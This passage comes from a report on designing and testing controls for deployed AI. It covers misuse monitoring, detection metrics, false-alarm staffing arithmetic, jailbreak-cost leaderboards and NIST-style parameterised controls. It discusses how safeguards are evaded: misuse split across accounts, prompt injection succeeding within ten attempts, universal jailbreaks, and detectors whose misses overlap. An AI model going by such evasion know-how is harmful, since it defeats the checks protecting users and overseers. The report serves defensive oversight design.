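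AACTT doesn't cover tools, records or how well someone must do the job, so a company would have to add those. Using AACTT can also produce a lot of paperwork. Presseau and colleagues suggest specifying only as much detail as is measurable, useful and practical, which probably means reserving the full framework for controls where confusion about roles could cause serious damage.

### Roles, steps and tools for misuse monitoring

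The control "monitor the deployed model for misuse and respond" is probably one of those. Usage monitoring is among the controls that apply to the most risks in the Credo AI catalogue, but the catalogue describes it in a single sentence about preventing patterns such as automated abuse and coordination between accounts.

Suppose that the company offers a general-purpose chatbot to the public. The head of trust and safety owns the control, and a named deputy covers her absences. The rest might look like this, with invented time limits:

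| Step | Who | With what | By when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag a suspicious conversation | Screening software, or anyone who reports one | Text of the conversation | Within a minute for the software |
| Read it, along with the account's last 30 days | Duty analyst | Stored conversations | Four hours after the flag |
| Dismiss, warn, or suspend for up to three days | Duty analyst | Suspension switch; written reason in the case file | Straight after reading |
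| Lift the suspension or close the account | Head of trust and safety | Case file | Before the three days end |
| Look for linked accounts | Investigator | Payment and login records | Two days after a suspension |
| Switch off a feature for everyone | Duty engineering manager, on the head's order | Feature switch; incident log | One hour after the order |
| Reread a sample of dismissed cases | Employee from another department | Case files and conversations | Monthly |

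The analyst can suspend an account without approval because speed matters and the company can reverse a mistake. Closing an account is more serious, so a second person decides. Switching off a feature affects every customer, and the product team will usually have reasons to keep it running. The table therefore assigns that decision to the head of trust and safety, who should not need the product team's consent.

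Analysts need enough technical knowledge to tell an attack on a server from routine maintenance, or a security engineer they can call. Someone has to be on duty all 168 hours of the week, and the number of analysts on each shift depends on how many alerts arrive. Crichton and colleagues warn about burnout among response staff, another reason to plan the hours properly.

The technology must store conversations for at least 30 days, because the analyst reads that much of an account's history. If the company's privacy policy promises to delete them after a week, she can't carry out the step as written. Before the company hires anyone, its legal and privacy teams therefore have to agree on how long to store conversations and who may read them.

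Reviewing accounts one at a time would also miss some misuse. A criminal planning a break-in could spread the questions over six accounts so that each account looks harmless. CSET's guide and the Credo AI catalogue both mention misuse across several accounts, and the table includes an investigator to look for it. The company may be unable to review some conversations at all, for instance if a business customer's contract keeps its data off the company's servers. The owner should list these blind spots in writing so that nobody takes a lack of alerts as proof that there is no misuse.

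### Companies too small to staff it

A start-up with eight employees can't run this arrangement. *What Do AI Standards Mean for Small and Medium Enterprises*, CSET's follow-up to the guide, acknowledges that most AI guidance assumes plentiful resources and that CSET's own guidance is probably still a burden for small firms.

CSET advises companies to give the work to existing staff. A current leader takes charge of AI, probably along with risk, compliance and ethics, and the company trains other staff for their extra duties. CSET stresses that the leader's responsibility should still be clear. This settles ownership but makes independence harder, because the founder who wants to launch the product may also be the only person who can delay it. CSET suggests using outside partners for some independent review. That could work for the monthly rereading of dismissed cases, but a monthly reviewer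 can't respond to overnight alerts.

At night, the start-up's screening program could suspend accounts by itself, and the founder could review each case in the morning. Some innocent customers would lose access until then. That seems tolerable for a homework helper but much less so for a tool that nurses use on night shifts.

A better option may be to build a product that needs less monitoring. CSET recommends giving an AI system only the access and functions it needs, and starting with a small pilot. A homework helper that can't run code or browse the web can be misused in fewer ways, so the founder should have fewer alerts to read.

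CSET also recommends renting AI from a provider, which then handles development, hosting and maintenance. The provider may also monitor for some misuse, but the start-up should find out what that monitoring covers. As a manageable start, the Cloud Security Alliance suggests getting the provider's audit report, looking for gaps that matter to one's own use, and raising them with the provider.

CSET argues that small firms can notice harm and react faster because their leaders see more of the operation and hear from customers more directly. It offers no data for this, but the claim is plausible. A founder who answers support emails may hear about a scam sooner than the responsible team at a large company, where complaints come in through a form and have to be passed on.

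Some firms will conclude that they are not ready for AI, which CSET regards as a responsible decision. They will still need at least one control, a policy on what staff may type into a chatbot, with someone to answer questions about it, because their staff may already be using AI. CSET cites a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn report which found that 75% of employees already used AI at work, and that 78% of that use happened without the employer's clearance or guidance.

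## How do you tell whether a control works, and how good must it be?

A company with a fully staffed team of misuse analysts can still miss most of the misuse. To find out whether it does, the company needs a success metric, which is a measured quantity with a target. The target also affects how many analysts the company needs, sometimes by a factor of ten.

### Activity, performance and outcome

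An activity metric counts work done, such as tests run or alerts read. A performance metric measures how well a control does its immediate job, such as the share of misuse it catches. An outcome metric measures the harm that the control prevents. For misuse monitoring, they might look like this:

| Type | Example | Can look good even if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity | Analysts read 98% of alerts within four hours | The software raises no alert for most misuse |
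| Performance | The software flags 90% of planted test cases | Criminals use methods that nobody planted |
| Outcome | People lose less money to scams written with the chatbot | The scammers have moved to another chatbot |

Information security metrics are divided similarly. Pearson IT Certification's *Security Metrics Development and Implementation Based on NIST Directives* lists implementation metrics, effectiveness or efficiency metrics, and impact metrics. It also advises organisations to measure only repeatable processes and to use data they can readily obtain. This advice is sensible, but it favours activity metrics, because a company's software already counts alerts and test runs. Activity metrics are better at revealing failure than success. If alerts sit unread for three days, the monitoring is clearly not working, but reading them promptly doesn't prove that it works.

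Some metrics are hard to interpret. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022) proposed that a good risk metric should measure the same value whoever applies it, and should measure what it is meant to measure. A difference in its value should also reflect a meaningful difference in risk, and the score should improve when the system does. The number of accounts suspended each month does badly on the last two criteria. It rises when detection improves, when more criminals sign up, or when analysts become stricter, so a manager who sees it double can't tell whether customers are safer.

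Piorkowski and his colleagues pointed out that US law sets the maximum energy use of refrigerators by capacity, in kilowatt hours per year. The AI rules of the time mostly prescribed processes and set no target values. New York City's law on AI in hiring, for example, required a bias assessment but set no passing score.

### Why prevented harm is hard to count

Nobody can directly observe how much harm a control prevents, because that depends on what would have happened without it. For common harms, a company can estimate it by comparing groups with and without the control. A bank, for example, could add a new check for half its customers and see which half loses less to fraud.

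When a harm is rare, there are too few events to compare outcomes with and without a control. Suppose a certain kind of disaster would happen once in 50 years on average, and a control halves the rate to once in 100 years. The chance of going ten years with no disaster is about 82% without the control and 90% with it, so ten such years would be very weak evidence that the control works.

A partial solution is to split the harm into factors and measure what one can. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, does this for misuse:

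expected loss = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt and the controls) × average severity of a success

A company can estimate the middle factor by staging attempts itself. The first factor is harder to estimate because, as Srivastava notes, attempts respond to the system and its controls. When a company tightens its monitoring, some people give up and others try harder. Severity is also hard to estimate because it may depend on what somebody does with the chatbot's answer months later. Even an excellent test of the monitoring therefore covers only the middle factor.

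Srivastava also recommends running the same tests with a control switched off and then on. In a hypothetical example, a failure leads to harm in 12 of 40 tests (30%) without the control and in 1 of 80 (1.25%) with it, an apparent reduction of 96%. But with so few tests both rates are uncertain, so Srivastava divides the highest plausible rate with the control by the lowest plausible rate without it. The result is 0.41, so the cautious conclusion is a reduction of at least 59%.

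### A million requests a day

Suppose the chatbot company receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which ten are misuse. (In practice it would not know the second number.) Its detector catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. Each day, that means:

- Misuse caught: 10 × 0.9 = 9 requests.
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 = about 1,000 requests.
- Review time: 1,009 alerts × 5 minutes = about 84 hours.
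- Staff: 84 hours ÷ 6 working hours each = 14 reviewers.

Only about one alert in 112 is real because, although the detector's error rate on harmless requests is very low, there are 100,000 harmless requests for every harmful one. To have 14 reviewers at work on any given day, the company needs about 20 if each works five days out of seven, before allowing for holidays and illness.

The false-alarm rate drives almost all of this cost:

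| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Review hours a day | Reviewers needed each day | Alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10,000 | 834 | 139 | 1 in 1,112 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 84 | 14 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 2 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1.6 | 1, part-time | 1 in 2 |

Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would add only about one alert a day if the false-alarm rate stayed the same, but it usually rises too. A typical detector gives each request a suspicion score, and the company chooses the score at which an alert goes off. Lowering that threshold catches more misuse but also flags more harmless requests. Suppose that raising the catch rate from 90% to 95% increases the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. The company would need about 70 reviewers a day instead of 14 to catch one extra case of misuse every two days.

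Five minutes per alert may also be too low, since the procedure described earlier has the analyst read the account's last 30 days of activity. At 15 minutes per alert, the work would require 42 reviewers instead of the original 14.

Reviewers make mistakes too, especially after a hundred false alarms in a row. If they recognise 80% of the real misuse that reaches them, the company identifies about seven cases a day instead of nine. If they also mistakenly suspend 2% of the innocent customers they review, they suspend 20 innocent people a day, nearly three times the number of real offenders they identify. Under Srivastava's method, human oversight counts only when somebody has measured it with planted errors at a realistic workload. The company could do this by adding test cases to the reviewers' queue without telling them which ones they are.

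Even when the company correctly identifies misuse, it may act too late to prevent the first harm. The analyst has four hours to read an alert, while the chatbot answers in seconds. By the time the company catches a customer asking for a scam email, the customer probably already has it, and the suspension can only prevent the next one.

### What 270 catches in 300 prove

The company can't measure its detector's 90% catch rate from ordinary traffic. About one missed case a day is among 999,000 unflagged requests, and reading them all at five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours. So a tester plants cases of misuse and counts how many the detector flags.

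Suppose it flags 270 of 300. The observed rate is 90%, but another 300 cases of the same kind would probably give a slightly different result. A standard formula estimates how far off the 90% might be:

- Standard error: √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300) = 0.0173.
- 95% confidence interval: 0.90 ± 1.96 × 0.0173, or 86.6% to 93.4%.

The Wilson formula, which is more accurate for rates close to 100%, gives 86.1% to 92.9%. With ten misuse requests a day, the company would miss between 260 and 510 a year.

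This test would support a promise by the company to catch at least 85% of misuse, but not a promise to catch at least 90%, even though the detector caught exactly 90% (270 of 300). The detector would have to catch 281 of the 300 for the lower end of the interval to exceed 90%. Srivastava would have the company set the threshold before testing and compare it with that lower end. Otherwise a manager can see 270 catches and then choose 85% as the target.

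The threshold should depend on how much misuse the company can tolerate, which varies by setting. A 90% catch rate lets through about 365 cases a year, which may be tolerable if most of them are clumsy spam. If the company could accept only about 36, it would need to catch 99%.

Proving a rate that high takes a test with almost no failures. By Srivastava's formula, after n trials with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That means 29 such trials for a rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The company would therefore have to plant 299 cases and catch every one to support its 99% figure.

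The same formula applies to false alarms, where small tests can be badly misleading. A company that tries 299 harmless requests with no false alarms has shown only that the rate is below 1%. A 1% rate would still require 139 reviewers a day. Harmless requests are plentiful, so the company can easily test thousands more.

All these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 300 planted cases are 30 ideas, each reworded ten times, they may give little more information than 30 independent cases. Catching 27 out of 30 gives an interval of 74% to 97%. Criminals also change their methods after a suspension, so the tester has to keep writing new cases.

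A target also needs a unit, such as the attack success rate per attempt or within ten attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) includes developers' own figures on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. An attack counts as successful in these figures if it works within ten attempts, and by this measure success rates have been falling but remain relatively high. If a detector catches each attempt 90% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past it in one attempt but a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten.

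### What separates one quality level from the next

Engineers in older industries often choose a target from a graded scale. The best-known example is safety integrity levels, which chemical plants use for equipment such as emergency shut-off valves. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four levels. For equipment that a plant rarely needs, level 1 means that it fails fewer than one in 10 times when needed, level 2 fewer than one in 100, level 3 fewer than one in 1,000 and level 4 fewer than one in 10,000. Higher levels also require stricter methods of design and checking, because design mistakes don't occur at random the way worn parts fail.

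A detector that misses 10% of misuse would fall just short of level 1. The comparison is loose, because the chatbot faces misuse every day and its detector, unlike a valve, has opponents trying to fool it. Still, it suggests that a 90% catch rate is modest by the standards of industrial safety.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests that research into equivalent levels for the most advanced AI could be useful, while acknowledging long-standing reservations about the industrial levels. It describes AI companies' own scales, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, as a potential analogue. But those scales first rate how dangerous a model is, then assign safeguards to each degree of danger. Bengio and colleagues note that companies' safety frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power.

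RAND, an American research institute, defines five levels of security against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to the attackers a company can keep out. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 the routine operations of leading state hackers, and level 5 those states' highest-priority operations. A company can use these definitions to decide what sort of tester to hire, at least for the lower levels. Nobody can hire a hostile state to test level 5, so a claim to have reached it rests largely on argument. According to Bengio and colleagues, some developers have committed to protection against syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security.

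The statement "red-teaming was done" specifies neither a failure rate nor an attacker, so it sets no standard of quality. It would be true whether two employees tried rude prompts for an afternoon or 20 specialists worked for six weeks. Bengio and colleagues report that the results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attacks they run and which tools the model can use. They also warn that finding no problems doesn't mean the risk is low.

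Some grading schemes still give credit for red-teaming simply because it was done. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades testing from S down to D, and one way to earn a B is to meet the condition "Red teaming is conducted". The higher grades require additional types of assessment, so a grade can rise without any test becoming harder. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) sorts a company's AI agents into three risk tiers and assigns controls to each, with "enhanced monitoring" in the middle tier and "continuous monitoring" at the top. The tiers help a company decide which controls it needs, but continuous monitoring can still miss most misuse.

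To set a pass mark for red-teaming, the chatbot company might write: "Five testers with experience of defeating AI filters spend 40 hours each on the live product. The product passes if none of them gets a working set of scam emails and fake login pages in under ten hours." Another company might think ten hours is far too short, but the two could then debate a specific threshold.

### Recent attempts to grade AI safeguards

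FAR.AI, a research organisation, measures safeguards by what it costs to defeat them. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards for many different requests. Where a search finds none, the leaderboard gives a statistical lower bound on the cost. It also proposes a minimal standard for safeguards. FAR.AI found that some safeguards held up well while others were defeated quickly and cheaply, with great variation between companies and between types of risk.

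The cost of an attack is a natural unit because a buyer or regulator can compare it with what a likely attacker could spend. But it depends on the method of attack. FAR.AI's estimates use random search, and a cleverer attacker might pay much less. Once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, others can use it for almost nothing until the company blocks it.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, starts from the problem that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. GovAI wants companies to report against shared benchmarks, including the share of harmless requests that their safeguards block. It also wants separate results for each way of offering a model, since the same model can have different safeguards on different platforms. It sketches composite "safeguard levels"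 to be judged against particular kinds of attacker, much as RAND does for theft. GovAI adds that current evaluations mostly cover the model itself and not what surrounds it, such as monitoring after deployment.

SecureBio, which works on preventing biological threats, describes a benchmark in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that tests both whether a model refuses dangerous biology requests and whether it answers safe ones. A model that refused every question would score perfectly on the dangerous requests but be useless to a biology student.

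Companies' own documents can be much less exact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which OpenAI considers checking that monitors detect harmful behaviour "with a high recall rate". Recall, the share of bad cases that a monitor catches, is a proper performance metric, but "high" could mean 70% or 99%. OpenAI also presented the check only as a possible example. The evaluators commended OpenAI for describing such checks and asked it to specify what evidence would be sufficient.

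Srivastava's method includes a ladder for the evidence behind a control:

- L0, present: the control exists and the company has a record of it.
- L1, designed: someone has reviewed the design and confirmed, among other things, that the model can't bypass the control.
- L2, observed: tests show that the control meets thresholds set in advance.
- L3, verified: an independent party has checked the test evidence.

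The misuse monitoring, with 270 catches in 300, could reach L2 if its threshold was 85% but would stay at L1 if it was 90%. A control that the company relies on to prevent very serious harm must reach L2, and Srivastava expects L3. The weakness is that the company chooses the threshold, so a detector with a 50% threshold could reach L3 while missing nearly half of all misuse. The ladder therefore grades how well the company knows its control's performance, and the company must still justify why that performance is good enough. Srivastava states that nobody has yet validated the method empirically. The audit levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead grade how deeply an auditor looks.

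Judging several safeguards together remains an open problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) makes no claim about the ideal combination, because how to measure safeguards' resistance to new attacks is still being researched. A separate Forum report describes early attempts by some developers and outside researchers to turn test results into estimates of the remaining risk. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is working on the same problem, and its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example safety case for misuse safeguards. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe.

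### How much depends on execution

Experts tend to rate AI controls as effective when they assume that companies carry them out properly. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures and four types of large-scale risk. Between 70% and 91% of the experts, depending on the risk, agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective. For filtering inputs and outputs, the measure closest to misuse monitoring, the range was 51% to 84%.

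But the survey asked the experts to assume that every measure was legally required, well implemented and overseen by a capable regulator. Several replied that effectiveness depended on significant "ifs", such as implementation and verification. Uuk and colleagues accept that the results may therefore overestimate how well some measures work in practice. Of the people they approached, 25% completed the survey, and only 8% of those worked in industry, where they might have seen these measures go wrong. The survey is reasonable evidence about which controls are worth trying, but it can't show how well a company must perform them, because it assumed good performance.

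In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers working on AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as running commands or querying databases. The developers had plenty of controls, including human approval, limits on tools and automatic checks of the agent's work, but they lacked a reliable way to find out whether the controls worked.

Ten of the 35 described trouble assessing risks. One, whose agent dealt with legal and compliance questions, said there was "almost no way to say that this is correct, this is incorrect". Without a set of right answers, nobody can calculate a catch rate. Others had too few examples from their clients, or doubted that standard benchmarks resembled live use. One developer had a clear threshold and regarded an IT agent that scored below 80% as actively harming the system.

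Thirteen developers said that mature controls for agents did not yet exist, and 17 worried that the controls they had were inconsistent. Many of those controls used a second language model to check the first, so the checker could be unpredictable too. One developer called this "introducing another point of failure".

These counts show how many people raised a problem, and others may have had it without mentioning it. All 35 worked for one company, and Lee and colleagues selected people with experience addressing risks, who may be more aware of them than most developers. Less experienced teams elsewhere probably find validation no easier.

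Bengio and colleagues consider content filters very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but report that some attacks still defeat them. They find little evidence on how well safeguards or risk management practices work in real use, and note that developers differ widely in how much they disclose. They also find no established way to validate a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable.

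A common response is to use several layers of safeguards, so that one catches what another misses. This helps only if the layers miss different things. Suppose one detector misses 10% of misuse and a second misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, only 2% of misuse gets past both. If the second misses everything the first misses, 10% still gets through, and the second adds only cost and false alarms. Srivastava would use the 10% figure unless someone has shown that the two fail independently. The chatbot company could check by running the same 300 planted cases through both detectors and counting how many of the 30 missed by the first are also missed by the second.

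## How can a control fit different contexts and still be testable?

The chatbot company's analysts have four hours to read an alert about possible misuse. If a regulator imposed that limit on every company, an eight-person start-up with a homework helper would need a night shift to read alerts that were mostly about children asking for finished essays. A company whose AI agent can run commands on customers' servers would comply even if the agent deleted files for three hours and fifty minutes before anyone read the alert. A requirement to "respond promptly" would suit both companies but give an auditor very little to test them against.

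A single control for all organisations therefore has to leave some terms open or impose the wrong number on some of them. A common solution is to let each organisation choose its own number and then hold it to that choice. How well this works depends on what happens when an organisation wants the least demanding number it can get away with.

### Reasons to leave the wording open

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by Australia's industry department, covers systems in which several AI agents affect one another's work. For each way such a system can fail, it lists controls that might help but does not prescribe any. The organisation chooses among them according to its exposure to the risk, the cost and its intended use. Reid and colleagues leave this choice open because a company may sensibly accept frequent failures if each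 one does little harm, so the same failure can justify very different controls in two deployments.

Organisations also differ in what they can do. A company that runs every agent in its claims-processing system can switch them all off, but a company whose agent deals with other people's agents on the open internet can switch off only its own. A universal rule to "halt every agent involved in an incident within ten minutes" would be reasonable for the first company but impossible for the second to follow.

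Fixed requirements go out of date, too. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a specific rule that requires developers to fine-tune models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method based on people's judgments of a model's answers. A law with that wording would tie developers to one technique even if somebody found a safer one. Numerical limits can also become outdated. A four-hour limit that suits a chatbot may be useless once the same company's product starts acting on its own answers. Reid and colleagues point out that agents work at machine speed, so a failure can spread before a person has time to intervene.

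A badly fitting rule also uses up money that the company could have spent on other safeguards.

But an auditor can't use a list of options as a criterion. Somebody has to choose from the list first and record the choice.

### When a fixed rule pays for itself

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) gives the usual economic account of this problem. In Kaplow's terms, a rule has its content before people act ("drive no faster than 50"), while a standard gets much of its content afterwards, when a judge or inspector applies it ("drive at a reasonable speed"). "Standard" here does not mean the kind of technical document that ISO publishes. Rules typically cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the right number. Standards tend to cost more to use, because everyone who wants to comply and whoever judges the result must interpret them.

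How often people will use the wording therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that a regulator would spend $300,000 on working out a sound time limit for misuse alerts, but only $20,000 on writing "respond promptly". Each company then spends $1,000 a year on showing that it meets the time limit, or $8,000 a year on lawyers and arguments about what "promptly" means. If n is the number of companies multiplied by the number of years, the total costs are:

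- Rule: $300,000 + $1,000 × n
- Standard: $20,000 + $8,000 × n

The two are equal when n is 280,000 ÷ 7,000, or 40. The pace of change matters because the regulator has to pay for a new rule whenever the old one goes out of date:

| Companies | Life of the rule | n | Cost of rule | Cost of standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2 years | 10 | $310,000 | $100,000 |
| 5 | 10 years | 50 | $350,000 | $420,000 |
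| 100 | 3 months | 25 | $325,000 | $220,000 |
| 100 | 2 years | 200 | $500,000 | $1,620,000 |

These invented figures leave out the harm from a time limit that doesn't suit a company's product. If a poor fit costs the average company an extra $7,000 a year, the rule loses its whole yearly advantage and never recovers the cost of writing it.

They also leave out the effect on behaviour, which favours rules. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to do what the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires. A company told to act "promptly" has to guess how soon that means. It also knows its own costs much better than the regulator does, so it can claim afterwards that four days was the fastest it could afford.

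Kaplow separates when a requirement's content is decided from how detailed it is. "Within four hours" is a simple rule, and a table of 30 time limits for different products and kinds of misuse is a complex one, but both are set in advance. A regulator can therefore fit a rule to more contexts by making it more complex, but this makes the document longer and adds boundaries to argue about. Research comparing broad and detailed rules for nursing homes has also shown that detailed rules are not always easier to apply consistently.

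### Starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues apply similar reasoning to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. They recommend that governments start mainly with high-level principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently build regulators' expertise. Over time, the requirements should probably become more like rules. They regard principles and rules as two ends of a spectrum, and the right point on it can differ between requirements. For example, a government might set a deadline for reporting accidents now but leave "adequate testing" undefined for a few years.

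The recommendation rests on seven assumptions:

- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks are changing fast.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are in the best position to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules.
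- Frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who disputes these assumptions may prefer more rules. Under the third and fourth assumptions, a company knows best how to make its product safe but has reasons to do less than it could. Close oversight is therefore essential to the proposal, because a government that adopted the principles without hiring inspectors would have something close to self-regulation.

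The assumption about regulators' judgement seems the most doubtful. Reviewing a company's plan is easier than writing one, since the company has to do the explaining. But a regulator can't reject a 70% catch rate as inadequate without some idea of what would be adequate, and deciding that is much of the work of writing a rule. The regulator can at least learn from several companies' plans before settling on a figure.

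The last assumption limits where the argument applies. A large developer can pay lawyers to interpret "safe and secure", but a start-up with eight employees may prefer a specific number to meet.

### Blanks that the organisation must fill

One compromise, used in computer security, is to publish controls with blanks that each organisation has to fill. NIST calls the controls in its large catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), "flexible and customizable", and much of that flexibility comes from these blanks, or parameters. Under NIST's glossary entry *organization-defined parameter*, an organisation can either assign its own value or select one from a list.

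Control AU-6 is a security relative of the misuse-monitoring example. It covers the review of audit records, which are logs of what people and programs did on a system. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, from the US programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, reproduces the current text, which has three blanks:

- how often the organisation reviews the records
- what inappropriate or unusual activity it looks for
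- which people or roles receive the findings.

The rest of the wording is the same for every organisation. Each one has to analyse the records, report what it finds, and adjust the amount of review when credible information shows that the risk has changed.

According to *2.2 security control structure*, part of an older edition of the catalogue, the values an organisation fills in become part of the control, and assessors compare its practice with the completed statement. A bank that wrote "daily" fails if it skipped a week, and the auditor doesn't have to decide what frequency is sufficient.

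A lax company could fill in the blanks with "once a year", "obvious break-ins" and "the office manager", and pass an audit with a nearly worthless control. The blanks still help a little, because a customer can compare "once a year" with a competitor's "daily".

An organisation can also fill a blank with another vague term. Tarleton State University's *AU-6* makes the people in charge of each system responsible for reviewing its logs "at a frequency appropriate for the level of risk". Two people would probably agree on who reviews the logs and who receives reports, because the university names them, but they could disagree about whether a monthly review was enough. A control can prevent this by accepting only a specific form of answer, such as a number of hours or days.

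Whoever relies on the control can deal with the lax company by setting a minimum. *AU-6 Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting*, from a copy of the catalogue on the compliance website myctrl.tools, shows a FedRAMP value of "at least weekly" for the first blank. Under that wording, a cloud provider can review its logs every hour but not once a year. FedRAMP's 2026 text lists no value for this control and places log review under its rules on detecting and responding to vulnerabilities. It still sets minimums for other controls. For the one on generating audit records, the provider must cover at least all components "where audit capability is deployed/available". That seems to leave out any component that can't produce logs, so a minimum can still leave gaps.

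The same method works for the control "monitor the deployed model for misuse and respond". A regulator could publish it with four blanks and a limit on each, and two companies might then complete it like this:

| Blank | Homework helper | Tool for security researchers | Limit on the choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to read an alert | Three days | 15 minutes | At most three days |
| Who reads it | The founder | Security engineer on duty | A named role that can suspend accounts |
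| What counts as misuse | Bullying; seeking other pupils' addresses | Attacks on systems the customer has no permission to test | At least every use that the company's terms ban |
| Share of planted cases caught | 80% | 95% | At least 75% |

Both versions are testable, and neither company has to adopt the other's numbers. A lax company would choose three days and 75%, and would write terms that ban as little as possible. The limits therefore have to be acceptable even when a company only just meets them, and the regulator has to revise them as products change. That brings back some of the work of writing rules, though a minimum is easier to agree on than a single right answer.

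### Baselines and overlays

An organisation facing hundreds of controls also has to decide which to use. A baseline is a ready-made starting set for systems of a given level of importance. An overlay adapts that set to a particular technology or setting by adding controls, changing their wording or recommending values for the blanks.

NIST is preparing a series of overlays for AI. In a draft outline from January, NIST (2026) describes one for predictive AI, with forecasting machinery breakdowns and screening job applicants as example uses. NIST assumes that the organisation has already implemented the agency's moderate baseline, so the overlay can focus on what AI changes.

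The general control for scanning a system for security weaknesses leaves the frequency blank. The draft overlay fills in three occasions: at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation sets from its own risk assessment. The first is clear. The second is useful because a retrained model may have new weaknesses, although the organisation still has to define "significant". The third lets the organisation choose the frequency, so a lax one could scan at deployment, describe every later change as minor and not scan again for five years.

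Of the 11 sample controls in the outline, this is the only one with a recommended parameter value; the others add only discussion. In one of those discussions, NIST expects organisations not to deploy a model unless it meets "organization-defined quality metrics". This makes deployment depend on a threshold, but the organisation sets that threshold itself. The outline is an early draft that NIST wrote partly to get comments on the level of detail, so later versions may contain more values.

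NIST planned to release the first full draft by June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. At the start of December, the project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the January outline as its latest overlay text. The project was renamed in October, after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST also lists overlays for generative AI, AI agents and AI developers.

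Other organisations do not have to wait for NIST. In *SAFE-AI*, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, selected controls from the same catalogue because NIST had not yet adapted it to AI. They match threats and controls to four parts of a system: its environment, the software platform, the model and the data. The guidance for a single control can differ between these parts, since restricting access to a server is a different job from restricting access to training data. *SAFE-AI* also includes interview questions and answers for assessors.

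An overlay restrains a lax company only if somebody requires the company to use it. NIST invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them, which saves careful companies a lot of work but also lets careless ones skip whatever looks expensive. A customer could guard against this by naming the overlay in a contract and requiring written reasons for every omission.

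### Tiers that depend on the risk

A regulator can also write several versions of a control and specify when each applies. Those conditions then matter as much as the wording of the control. If a rule requires round-the-clock monitoring only for "high-risk" products, a lax company will conclude that its product isn't high-risk.

Reid and colleagues use a trigger that is harder to dispute. Their three tiers depend on the least amount of governance that the interacting agents have in common:

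- Singular governance: one organisation runs every agent, such as the agents in an internal help desk.
- Federated governance: several organisations' agents meet under shared rules, as they might in an online marketplace.
- Open environments: agents deal with unknown agents and no central authority governs them all.

An organisation's tier depends on where it chooses to deploy its agents, regardless of how capable they are. An auditor could check much of this from network records and contracts. If the records show that a company's purchasing agent negotiates with unknown sellers' agents, the company can't plausibly claim to be in the first tier.

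But an organisation can use the tiers only to decide which problems and possible controls to consider. The tiers don't set a level of performance, and Reid and colleagues didn't intend them to. To make them testable, somebody would have to attach requirements to each tier, such as a daily spending limit for any agent that deals with strangers.

A precise trigger also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. If stricter monitoring begins at one million users, a company with 1.2 million might split its chatbot into two products. Counting users across the whole company would prevent this. Using several triggers would also help, since an agent with only 500 users probably deserves stricter monitoring if it can access their bank accounts.

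### Targets that need a justification

For some controls, nobody outside the organisation knows enough to set even a sensible minimum. The organisation can then set its own target, as long as it explains the choice to somebody who can reject it.

Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, made an early attempt to organise this for AI in an assessment catalogue published in German in 2021. In the English edition, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) argue that quality criteria depend heavily on how people use the system, while the measures that meet them depend heavily on the technology. A system that analyses job applications needs different treatment from one that inspects car bodies.

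The catalogue has developers and assessors work in a fixed order. They start with what needs protection, then analyse the risks and set objectives. Next come criteria for meeting the objectives, then the measures, and finally an overall assessment. For the job application system, an employer might reason as follows:

1. Protection: a wrongly rejected applicant may lose a livelihood, so the need is high.
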